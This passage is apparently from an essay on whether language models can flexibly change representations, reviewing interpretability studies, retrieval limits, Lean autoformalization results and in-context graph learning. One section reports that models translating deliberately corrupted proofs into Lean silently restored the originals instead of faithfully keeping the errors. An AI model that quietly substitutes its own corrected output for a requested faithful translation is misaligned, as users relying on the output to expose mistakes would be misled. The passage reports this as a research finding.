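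In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", vectors moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less definite about the day, while their angle still matched one of the two days. Llama thus appears to code the day by angle, in seven discrete steps, and confidence by graded distance from the centre. The evidence for the confidence code is weaker because Gupta and colleagues observed the movement but did not test whether the model uses it. Still, the discrete code for days and the separate direction for clock time both passed a causal test, and they differ in form as well as in what they represent.

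### Numbers as magnitudes and as cycles

Models hold numbers in several codes at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the vector for a number a is close to a fixed matrix multiplied by the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with one cosine and one sine for each T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

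The first entry is the number's magnitude. Each cosine and sine pair gives the number's position on a circle, and that position repeats every T steps. For 37, the T = 10 circle gives the last digit, 7, and the T = 2 circle shows that it is odd. These codes suit different purposes. Magnitude shows that 37 is close to 38 and far from 87, while on the T = 10 circle 37 and 87 are in the same place.

Circles are also convenient for adding. On the circle for last digits, 6 is six tenths of the way round and 8 is eight tenths. Adding the two angles gives fourteen tenths of a turn, which ends at four tenths, and 4 is the last digit of 14. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add numbers by combining rotations like this.

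To test whether the models use the code, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum, replaced the vector of the first number with the one their formula gives for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual vector for the different number and 3.09 for a polynomial formula with equally many terms. The circles without the magnitude gave 6.83, so the magnitude contributes little to addition. In three other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the formula did worse than a general-purpose summary of the vectors. Numbers probably have further structure in these models that nobody has described yet.

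### Changing codes in the middle of a calculation

A system could have many codes and still be unable to translate a problem from one to another. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B makes such a translation within a single pass when it answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, although the months lie on a circle with twelve positions and the obvious method would be to turn half a circle from August.

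Feucht and colleagues established this by transplanting activations between tasks. At layer 18, they located the part of the vector that carries the answer and copied it from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months. Llama then tended to answer "February", about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. They also copied the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. In over 60% of such cases, the model produced the expected number or that number plus 100, such as 14 or 114. It never produced a month. The circular representation of months did not appear at the final position until about layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

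Within layer 18's feed-forward network, 28 neurons do most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the network's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which adds on a circle of one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. According to Goodfire, a company whose researchers took part in the study, the model computes these small sums in parallel, and together they identify the answer. Switching off the two neurons that distinguish odd from even moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

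Parallel pathways also occur in a commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to *Language model mysteries revealed*, a news summary of Anthropic's research, experiments that changed Claude's internal states showed that it does mental arithmetic along parallel paths.

These results undermine the contrast between geometric and algebraic representation. Turning a circle by one angle and then by another follows the same rules as adding numbers and discarding whole cycles, so a geometric code can do some algebra exactly. The complaint about reliability is better supported. For many month questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transplant showed that it had computed the correct sum, 30, but failed to convert it to a month. Llama also could not do the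 same arithmetic when asked explicitly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24.

If premise 3 means that a language model has only one format, it is false for the models in these experiments. Most of them are small open models from 2024 or earlier, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about transformers in general. Llama also changes representation, in the sense of translating, when it converts months to numbers and back. This is a much smaller change than the mutilated checkerboard problem requires, because Llama follows a routine it learned in training.

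### How context moves concepts

Context changes a word's vector, as it does for "bank", but it might shift every concept in the same way. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this in 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about a thousand words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept") and in sentences that drew attention to one aspect, such as the word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. For each word w and context τ, they computed the displacement

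φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, neutral)

where r is the vector at the word. Context did not simply push all words the same way. The direction that accounted for most of the variation in the displacements still accounted for only 7 to 15% of it.

The differences depended partly on meaning. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32 in the four models for which Hu and colleagues give details. The displacements of abstract words deviated more from the average direction than those of concrete words, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41 for concreteness. These effects are modest, since even a correlation of −0.41 leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. The pattern also carried over from one model to another. Hu and colleagues measured how similarly words moved in Qwen2.5-7B, where "justice" might move much as "freedom" does and quite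 unlike "hammer". They used these similarities to predict how held-out words would move in models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and the predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled similarities.

The relations between vectors are more stable than the individual vectors. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA3-70B supply the word for each of a set of object descriptions. They varied the examples that came before each description and compared the patterns of similarity among the concepts. The pattern after one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and the pattern after 24 examples correlated with it at 0.97. Across 67 models, those whose pattern was closer to LLaMA3-70B's also tended to do better at other language and reasoning tasks. Gupta and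 colleagues saw a similar result on a small scale, where the text before a weekday shifted all seven days together but left their arrangement around the circle largely unchanged.

A critic could reasonably describe this as a single map of concepts that context shifts. Stable relations are useful because they let a model use information about the moon in a new sentence. But the contexts in these studies only emphasized different aspects of familiar concepts, and none required a concept to take on new relations. Experiments that give old words new meanings can test whether a model can do that. The studies by Hu and Xu and their colleagues also measured similarity without intervening, so they don't show which parts of the displacement affect the model's answers.

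### What a fixed width limits

A fixed width does impose limits that one can prove. The clearest one concerns the output. Llama-3.1-8B computes the scores of its roughly 128,000 tokens as

s = Wh

where h is the final vector of 4,096 numbers and W is a matrix with 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Every possible list of scores is a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns, so all the lists lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions within a space of 128,000. To produce every possible set of probabilities, the model would need 127,999 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tokens because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

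If the final vector has too few dimensions, some words can never score highest. Suppose the vector is a single number h, and the words "cold", "warm" and "hot" have weights −1, 0 and 1. "Hot" scores highest when h is positive and "cold" when h is negative, so "warm" can never score higher than both. With two dimensions, the three words could be placed at equal distances around a circle, and each could score highest. Similarly, 4,096 dimensions are enough to let each of 128,000 tokens score highest, though not to allow every combination of probabilities among them. This limits how precisely a model can set the probabilities for the next token. It has little effect on flexibility, because any representation the model can write down takes many tokens, and each token gets its own set of scores.

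Search systems face a more serious restriction. Many of them convert each document and each query into a single vector and return the documents whose vectors best match the query. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions d such a system needs if every set of k documents out of n has to be the correct result of some query. If vectors have length 1 and the correct documents must outscore all others by at least 2γ, they prove that

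d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof rests on the fact that different sets require different queries, and the required margin keeps the query vectors at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points with that spacing fit in d dimensions. With γ = 0.1 and ten million documents, being able to return every set of 1,000 takes at least 4,257 dimensions, more than the largest embeddings in research use, which have around 4,096.

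Weller and colleagues also built a test with very easy questions, such as who likes a certain food, each with two correct documents. With 50,000 documents, leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct ones into their top 100 results. With only 46 documents, the best model found fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two results. The theorem does not explain the failure on 46 documents, because the formula requires just 3 dimensions for all pairs of them. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly instead of computing them from text, 12 dimensions were enough. The models had 1,024 or more, so they must have made poor use of their dimensions.

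When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the 46 documents and all 1,000 questions as text, it answered every question correctly. A transformer with a document in its context keeps separate vectors for every token and can attend to different ones for different questions. The retrieval theorem applies when a system has to compress a document into one vector before anyone knows the question, so it doesn't limit what a model can do with text in its context. It does apply to a chatbot that looks things up in an embedding-based memory, where the search may miss an analogy with an apparently unrelated document.

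### What a fixed number of layers limits

Depth matters more for flexibility than width does. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and a text lists a series of swaps. A model that has to name the final cup immediately can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of items, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. A model with a fixed number of layers can't use this method if the list is too long, and the results from complexity theory that Millière and Buckner mention show that no method of this kind can solve certain problems.

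Calendar arithmetic uses most of Llama's 32 layers. The model has the sum after 18 layers, and the circle of months appears four to seven layers later. A further calculation that had to start from the resulting month would have at most ten layers left.

Writing removes this restriction. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, each pass needs to apply only one swap, and the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. Written tokens are also the only way for a late layer's result to reach the early layers. When a model processes a new token, each layer can use what the layers below it computed at earlier positions, but an early layer has no access to what a late layer computed there.

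Solving an insight problem usually involves trying one representation, noticing that it fails and using what was learned to try another. A model that must answer immediately has to do all of this within a few dozen layers, whereas a reasoning model can write out the failed attempt and start again from a new description. Tests that forbid intermediate steps are therefore weak evidence of what a reasoning model can do, although a model that can write out its steps may still fail to find a better representation.

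### A fixed repertoire of codes

A critic who accepts all this could still argue from the fixed weights instead of the single space. Training produced the circles, the magnitude code and the neurons that add. While answering, the model can put new values into these codes, but it cannot change the weights that process them. A new arrangement of vectors would help only if the existing weights happened to process it suitably. On this view, a language model has many formats but cannot add new ones, so it fails on any problem that needs a format it lacks.

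The calendar experiments lend this some support. For a question about months, a circle of twelve would give the answer without any conversion. Llama still uses its base-10 routine, and it makes most of its mistakes where the answer passes the end of the year. The similarity between models also suggests that their codes reflect the language they learned from more than the demands of any particular problem. However, the calendar experiments also show that a fixed routine can have many uses, because the same 28 neurons add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

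A fixed set of basic operations need not limit what a system can represent. A computer's processor has a fixed set of instructions, but it can run programs that nobody had thought of when it was made, because programs are stored in memory, which can change. A language model's context could play the same role as that memory. If the context defines a new notation, a model whose fixed weights are good at following definitions can apply it, much as an induction head can copy a made-up name that never occurred in training. The model would not need a new internal code for each new representation.

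The critics' best response is that a processor needs a programmer. If a person supplies the notation, that person has done the restructuring, as Roitblat argues about chess and Bongard problems. For the comparison to work, the model itself would have to notice that its current representation is not helping, write a better one and reason with it. Fixed-width vectors and fixed weights do not rule this out, so premise 4 does not follow from the architecture, but circles and adding neurons do not show that models can do it. A convincing test would give a model a problem that is hard as stated, with no hint about how to restate it, and check whether the model's own restatement makes the solution possible.

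## Switching between formalisms

Algebra, program code and formal logic each make some steps easy and others hard, so a flexible solver should be able to move between them. The solver has to choose a formalism unprompted, translate the problem into it, and reason correctly within it.

Each of these three abilities needs its own test. To test translation, an examiner compares the formal version with the original text and ignores whether it leads to an answer. To test reasoning, the examiner supplies a correct formal version and checks what the model derives from it. Choice is the hardest to test, because the prompt must not hint at a formalism and the examiner has to know how well the model would have done with the alternatives. A correct final answer does not establish any of the three abilities, since the model may have remembered it.

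### Thirty-five heads and ninety-four legs

An old puzzle shows how different formalisms make different things easy. A cage holds chickens and rabbits, with 35 heads and 94 legs in total. How many of each are there?

In algebra, with c chickens and r rabbits, the puzzle becomes

c + r = 35

2c + 4r = 94

Doubling the first equation gives 2c + 2r = 70. Subtracting this from the second leaves 2r = 24, so there are 12 rabbits and 23 chickens. The same steps give r = L/2 − H for any number of heads H and legs L.

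A short program can instead try every number of rabbits from 0 to 35 and print those for which 4r + 2(35 − r) equals 94. It prints 12. The programmer has to write down the condition but not solve it, and can easily change the puzzle. If the cage may also hold six-legged beetles, the equations no longer have a single solution, but a program with a second loop lists all seven. However, the output doesn't show why these are the solutions, and the program must be run again for every new pair of totals.

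The third method is to suppose that every animal stands on two legs. That accounts for 70 legs and leaves 24. Each rabbit has two of the remaining legs, so there are 12 rabbits. This is easy to do in one's head and makes it obvious why the answer is right. It also shows that the total number of legs can't be odd, because the legs left over come in pairs.

The supposition and the subtraction are the same calculation, since 2c + 2r is the number of legs if every animal has two. In algebra, subtracting a multiple of one equation from another is routine, but in prose someone has to think of the rabbits standing up. Translating a problem into the right formalism can therefore make an insight unnecessary.

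As with the mutilated checkerboard, an altered version of the puzzle is a better test than the published one. If one rabbit has lost a leg, the cage has 93 legs and the formula gives 11.5 rabbits. A solver who understands the supposition finds 23 legs left over, adds the missing one and halves the total to get 12 again.

### Translating proofs into Lean

Researchers have studied translation most closely in mathematics, using the programming language Lean. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean as code, and a core program called the kernel checks each proof against its statement. Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematical prose into such a language by a machine. The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the Lean statement, but it can't check whether the statement or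 the proof matches the meaning of the original text.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested for such mismatches by putting errors into proofs. For example, they might change the 14 to 16 in "from 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14, so x = 7". A faithful translation should contain the 16, so that Lean can expose the mistake. They made 2,637 edits of this and similar kinds to proofs of competition and textbook-style problems, and gave the edited proofs to seven models.

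The models mostly undid the changes. When the edit was to a number in the proof of a competition problem, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro restored the original in 95.9% of the outputs where the number could be identified. Even when the edit was in the theorem itself, it restored the original content in 73 to 86% of such outputs. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, two systems built for translating proofs, kept 41.8% and 26.1% of the changed numbers and symbols in proofs, compared with an average of 6.3% for the other five models. Rewording a proof without changing its content also affected the results, with Gemini's share of fully correct translations on the competition problems varying between 17.2% and 22.5%.

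The prompts may partly explain these results, because they asked for Lean code that compiles. A faithful translation of a false step usually won't compile, so the prompts encouraged repairs. People also correct slips when they copy out a proof. However, a translator that silently corrects errors can't be used to find them, and Gui and colleagues conclude that current models tend to prove the theorem in their own way instead of translating the given proof. In the heads-and-legs puzzle, the corresponding failure would be writing the usual equations when the text says that a rabbit has lost a leg.

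### Reasoning inside Lean

The evidence is much more favourable when the statement is already in Lean. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) contains 341 tasks drawn from 24 advanced mathematical sources. For each task, experts wrote the theorem and the definitions it needs in Lean, and the model had to supply the proof. The models could search Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and test their attempts, spending up to $200 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 281 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 211 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 201. Every model failed on the same 59 tasks.

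The sources go beyond what Mathlib covers, so these tasks take more than applying known rules to a given statement. Of Astra's 281 solutions, 92.9% used auxiliary lemmas it had added and 73.3% introduced new definitions. Such supporting material made up about 94% of the proof code. Passing the kernel's check shows that a model can extend the vocabulary of a formalism and then reason correctly with what it has added. As Arnal and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the new definitions are good ones that other mathematicians would want to use.

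To check whether the models were really translating, Arnal and colleagues reran two of them without the textbook proof that the benchmark supplies with each task. Claude Opus 5 completed 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 136 with it and 133 without. Some runs without the textbook found shorter arguments that suited Lean better. This fits the finding that models reconstruct a proof more readily than they follow one, and doing so did not hurt their performance here.

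A larger project combined translation and reasoning. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has about 13 million lines of code and uses some 29,500 intermediate theorems, which the agents both stated and proved. People suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

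The agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from earlier community projects, so they did not discover why the theorem is true. Expressing the argument in Lean was still a huge task, which mathematicians had expected to take years. The blueprint for the first phase of their own project runs to 86 pages. Mistranslated intermediate statements may have slowed the agents, but they can't invalidate the result, because Lean checked the whole proof down to its three standard axioms, and another program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the community project, called the work an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement".

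Not long ago such work needed closer supervision. The software company Galois reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager" to guide it through the whole proof. On this evidence, transformers can reason at length inside a strict formalism. But developers care about Lean and train models to use it, so the same may not hold for less familiar formalisms.

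### Unfamiliar conventions and unhelpful notations

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models familiar tasks with one convention changed, such as addition in base 9. The best models of the time did clearly worse than on the ordinary versions, which suggested that part of their skill was habit tied to common conventions. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes a dataset of this kind with several bases, and one of its examples is 14 + 57 in base 8. Adding 4 and 7 gives eleven, which is one eight and three ones, so the 1 carries and the answer is 73. A model that falls back on base 10 will answer 71.

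Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did not automatically remove the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained this way, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary questions to 41.2% on questions with rules that contradict familiar facts. The smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The test changed the rules of the problems rather than their notation, and the models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the results don't establish how the strongest reasoning models would do in base 9.

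A good score from a reasoning model would also mean something different from a good score in 2023. The base-7 tests in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) let models write up to 10,240 tokens per answer, which is more than enough to convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back. A model that does so has avoided reasoning in the unfamiliar notation, but it has also switched to a more convenient one, which is the flexibility that critics say is missing. Only the written steps can show whether a model converted the numbers or added them in base 7.

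A more direct way to measure the effect of notation is to keep the problem the same and change only how it is written. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, did this with simulated logic circuits, each with 5 or 6 inputs and 12 to 16 gates. They wrote every circuit in 15 notations and asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, how many outputs would change if one input flipped.

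| Notation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Boolean expressions, such as G1 = AND(A, B) | 100% |
| Lisp tree (nested brackets) | 93.75% |
| English prose | 88.75% |
| Reverse Polish notation (operator after its inputs) | 71.25% |
| Matrix | 27.5% |
| Partial truth table | 21.25% |
| Signal propagation trace | 12.5% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to order. Boolean expressions list the gates in the order signals pass through them, so a model that writes one token at a time can follow the list. They report that all 15 versions carry the same information. This claim matters most for the lowest scores, because a truth table with missing rows or a record of a single run would not normally be enough to predict the effect of flipping an input. The poor result for the matrix is easier to interpret.

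Qwen did better with English than with most of the formal notations, so a formalism isn't automatically better than prose. A notation helped when it suited both the problem and the way the model works through a text.

### Choosing a formalism unprompted

The circuit experiment also bears on whether models choose a more convenient formalism, though Yang and colleagues did not design it to test this. Someone who has to work with an awkward matrix can first rewrite it as Boolean expressions. Qwen had room to do this, since its answers to the matrix version averaged 1,776 tokens and an entire prompt in Boolean form took about 253. If it had rewritten the circuits correctly, it should have come close to the 100% it achieved on Boolean expressions. It scored 72.5 percentage points lower, so either it rarely tried to rewrite them or it made mistakes when it did, and the scores alone don't show which.

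The cost of a poor choice can be defined more generally. Let p(f) be the probability that a model solves a given problem when an examiner tells it to use formalism f, and let f* be the formalism it picks when left to itself. The cost is then

max p(f) − p(f*)

where the maximum is over all the formalisms in the test. Averaging this over many problems gives the accuracy that a model loses by choosing badly. It's a better measure than counting how often the model picks the best option, because a wrong choice between two equally good formalisms costs nothing.

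*Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) compared code with prose in six models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. Neither was best for every task, and the differences between methods were large enough that the study saw great potential in a system that chooses case by case. Code made the models worse at questions about dates, which the study attributes to the tighter constraints that code places on reasoning. Models that had to answer in code also sometimes wrote programs that resembled prose reasoning. An extreme case would be a program for the heads-and-legs puzzle that just prints "12", which gains nothing from being code. These models are two years old and their successors have had far more training in when to run code, so the scores should carry little weight now, but the finding that the best method depends on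 the task is more likely to still hold.

In Anthropic's account of the Fermat project, an agent switched formalisms without being asked to. On the fifth day, it had to classify line bundles, a type of geometric object, on a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. It first described the line bundles by how they look on parts of the curve, but this approach failed because it relied on a simplification that doesn't hold on this curve. The agent then looked for an alternative and described each line bundle by pairs of polynomials, one for each line, whose values at every glued point agree up to a fixed factor. It recognised that a theorem by the mathematician John Milnor justifies this description.

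This is much closer to what critics ask for than following an instruction to use algebra. The agent wrote in its reasoning that one representation was failing, and the replacement made progress possible. But the agent chose a known method rather than creating one. This is also a single episode from a run that produced about six billion tokens. Claude selected most of the excerpts that Anthropic published, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematical claims in them. The example shows that agents can switch formalisms unprompted, but not how often they stay with a failing approach.

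### What changes inside the model

A model that handles English, French and code might convert them all into one internal form or process each separately. Lindsey and colleagues found a mixture of the two when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features, including ones for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages, while other features tracked which language the answer should be in. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym instead in each language, which shows that it uses the shared features. However, the experiment compared only natural languages, so it doesn't establish that a paragraph and a pair of equations lead to the same internal state.

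Yang and colleagues tried to explain their circuit results by measuring how Qwen's attention is spread over the text and how similar it is from layer to layer. They read higher values as a sign that a notation activates and organises knowledge better. Their figures don't fit this well, because the partial truth table scored higher than the Lisp tree on both measures, yet Qwen answered only 21% of questions correctly with the table and 94% with the tree.

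A study of Google's Gemma-2 models suggests that different kinds of context bring different internal processes into play. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, treated the residual-stream vectors at successive tokens as points on a path. If xₖ is the vector at token k, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ. They measured how sharply the path bends as the angle between one step and the next:

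cₖ = arccos( vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) )

An angle of zero means the path continues in a straight line. A straight path might make the next token easier to predict, because the model could extend the line.

In Gemma-2-27B, paths through the middle layers were straighter for ordinary stories than for the same tokens in random order. Hosseini and colleagues placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and listed them in the order a random walk reached them. As the context included more of the walk, the model picked up the grid's structure, giving higher scores to words that were neighbours on it, and the paths became straighter.

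The result was different when the context consisted of questions and answers, such as "Latvia" followed by "Riga". As examples accumulated, the path straightened over the repeated formatting before each answer but not over the answers themselves, even though the analysis included only cases that the model got right. With riddles, the path over the answer bent more with eight examples than with none. Hosseini and colleagues compare the model to a Swiss Army knife, with different mechanisms for different contexts.

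This is evidence against the idea that a language model treats every context in one fixed way. The conclusion that the model has a toolkit goes a little further than the measurements. The lack of straightening over answers shows only that this measure misses whatever the model does there, and doesn't identify a second tool. Hosseini and colleagues studied only one family of models and made no interventions, so the straight paths might not affect the model's output. Even if the toolkit exists, the format of the context seems to determine which tool the model uses. To choose a formalism because the current one isn't working, the model would have to respond to its own lack of progress.

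### Solvers, checkers and paper

A language model can write down the two equations for the cage and pass them to an equation solver. A critic can object that the model has handed the formalism to the solver, and that the flexibility belongs to the combined system or to whoever built the solver. The best evidence for this objection comes from AutoformBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed 163 of the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill when it could use tools, but only 6 when it had to write the whole proof in one attempt.

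That comparison removed both the tools and the chance to revise. A narrower test on 72 tasks let the model keep revising but removed particular tools. Sol normally completed 43 or 44 of the tasks. It did about as well without the search tool, and almost as well without one of the two ways of running Lean. Without both ways, it completed 4. The model therefore depended above all on finding out whether its code was correct. Lean can fill in some routine steps automatically, but when an attempt fails, it reports the error and the model has to come up with another approach. People need this feedback too, since few could write a long Lean proof that compiles on the first attempt.

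Defenders reply that people delegate too. Hardly anyone multiplies six-digit numbers without paper, yet we still say they can multiply. The comparison fits the model's written reasoning, which stores intermediate results as paper does while the model carries out every step. It fits an equation solver less well, because the solver carries out the steps itself. Calling a solver doesn't show that a model can do the algebra, just as using a calculator doesn't show that a person can do the arithmetic.

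Computers could solve equations long before there were language models, but someone had to decide to use equations, translate the cage problem into them and interpret the result. A model that does these things still does the parts of the task that make up representational flexibility. The evidence from Lean does have a real weakness, because in both AutoformBench and the Fermat project, people had already chosen the formalism and told the models to use it.

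The Fermat project depended on another representation that people, rather than the agents, supplied. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of what they had proved and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes how the platform divides a large theorem into small tasks and maintains a graph of which results depend on which. The agents added tens of thousands of theorems to this graph and used it to decide what to prove next, much as a person would use a good diagram.

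## Changing what a concept means within a single context

A familiar word can acquire new relations in the middle of a conversation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, give the example of a new product called "strawberry". Someone who hears about it starts to connect the word with prices and launch dates, but still knows what the fruit is. In a language model, ordinary context shifts the vectors of familiar words, but mostly by emphasising one aspect of their existing meaning. Park and colleagues built a task in which words take on relations unrelated to their usual meanings.

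### Words on a hidden grid

In the graph tracing task, the researchers arrange 16 common words at random in a 4 × 4 grid and link each word to the ones directly beside, above and below it, forming a graph (a set of points with links between some of them). They then take a random walk, starting at one word and repeatedly moving to a randomly chosen neighbour, and write down the words they pass: "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera" and so on. The model receives only this list, with no mention of a grid, and has to predict the next word.

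Any neighbour of the current word is a correct prediction, so Park and colleagues scored the model by the total probability it gave to neighbours. If "apple" is in a corner next to "bird" and "house", a model that gives "bird" a probability of 0.5 and "house" 0.3 scores 0.8. They also tested words arranged in a ring, where the input was randomly chosen pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

To see how Llama-3.1-8B represented the words, the researchers averaged the vectors at each word's recent occurrences. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the words along the first two directions. Early in the walk, the plot showed no sign of the grid. After enough steps, the words were in roughly the right positions in plots of the deeper layers. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6,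 as one would expect of two fruits, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, as the ring required. Smaller Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

Park and colleagues call such an arrangement an in-context representation. They connect it with conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. On that theory, a word with new neighbours has gained some new meaning, but a place on a grid adds very little. For example, one can't infer from the position of "apple" on the grid whether apples are edible.

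### The shuffled week

Words such as "apple" and "sand" are barely related, so a new arrangement of them conflicts little with what Llama has already learned. The days of the week are a harder case because Llama already represents them in calendar order around a circle, as Engels and colleagues had found in related models. Park and colleagues put the seven days on a ring in shuffled order and gave Llama pairs of days that were neighbours on that ring.

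The old circle stayed in the first two principal components. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, so it accounted for less of the variation between the vectors. Llama still predicted neighbours on the new ring well once the context contained enough pairs.

The new order never displaced the old one, but this isn't necessarily a failure to revise. A person who learns a shuffled week for a game still remembers that Tuesday follows Monday, and would be worse off forgetting it. Keeping both orders in separate subspaces lets later layers use either. This is also a clear example of one vector space holding two incompatible arrangements of the same words.

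### Measuring the fit between vectors and graph

A map drawn from two components can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured how closely the full vectors match the graph. Their measure, Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared distances between linked words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all linked pairs i and j

where hᵢ is the average vector of word i. The energy is low when neighbours on the graph have similar vectors. It is also low when all the vectors are close together, whatever their arrangement, so later studies divide it by the same sum over all pairs, linked or not.

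Suppose three words form a path, with a linked to b and b linked to c, and for simplicity each word's vector is a single number. If a, b and c are at 0, 4 and 1, the two links contribute 4² + 3² = 25 and the unlinked pair, a and c, contributes 1² = 1. The normalised energy is then 25/(25 + 1), or about 0.96. If the words are at 0, 1 and 2, the links contribute 1² + 1² = 2 and the unlinked pair contributes 2² = 4, so the normalised energy is 2/(2 + 4), or about 0.33.

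Whether a normalised energy counts as low depends on the graph. A 4 × 4 grid has 24 links among 120 pairs of words, so vectors that were all equally far apart would have a normalised energy of 24/120 = 0.2. Vectors arranged in a perfect flat grid would have about 0.04.

In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues inferred that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. They proposed that the model in effect searches for the arrangement with the least energy. They also proved that vectors that minimise the energy without collapsing to a point would produce maps like the ones they saw.

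### Copying as a rival explanation

A much simpler method also works. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so a model can look up what followed "apple" earlier in the list and predict that. Park and colleagues considered this possibility. If words appeared at random, the chance that one of n words had already occurred somewhere in a list of length l would be

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

A perfect copier would be right whenever the current word had occurred before. With 16 words, the chance of that is already 96% after 50 steps. Llama improved far more slowly. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reports a replication in which it took about a thousand words to reach 90%. This rules out a perfect copier, but a copier that needs many repetitions before it settles on a pattern could improve just as slowly.

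Arditi argues that Llama is such a copier. The mechanism is the one that completes the made-up name "Zorblat", in which an induction head relies on an earlier previous-token head. Arditi found these heads in Llama using the method from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Switching off the four strongest induction heads cut accuracy on the grid from about 90% to 60%. Switching off the two strongest previous-token heads cut it to below 60%, and switching off 32 of them cut it to about 30%. Switching off 32 randomly chosen heads cut it only to about 85%.

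Copying can also explain the map. A previous-token head mixes each word's vector with that of the word before it, which in a walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector becomes a blend of itself and its neighbours. On the path a–b–c, suppose the three words start with vectors a, b and c of length 1 at right angles to each other. All three distances are then equal, and the normalised energy is 4/6, or about 0.67. If we add to each vector the average of its neighbours, we get

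a′ = a + b

b′ = b + (a + c)/2

c′ = c + b

The new vector b′ lies halfway between a′ and c′, so the words now sit evenly spaced on a straight line in the right order, without any search for structure. The normalised energy is 0.33. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors on a grid, and one round of mixing was enough to make the grid visible on the map. In Llama itself, switching off the previous-token heads destroyed the map, while switching off the induction heads left it intact but still lowered accuracy. Arditi concludes that the map is a by-product of how the model solves the task.

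The mixing model is crude, as Arditi acknowledges. Real heads transform a vector before adding it. Also, previous-token heads work from the start of a text, but the grid becomes clear only late in the walk.

### Whether the model uses the map

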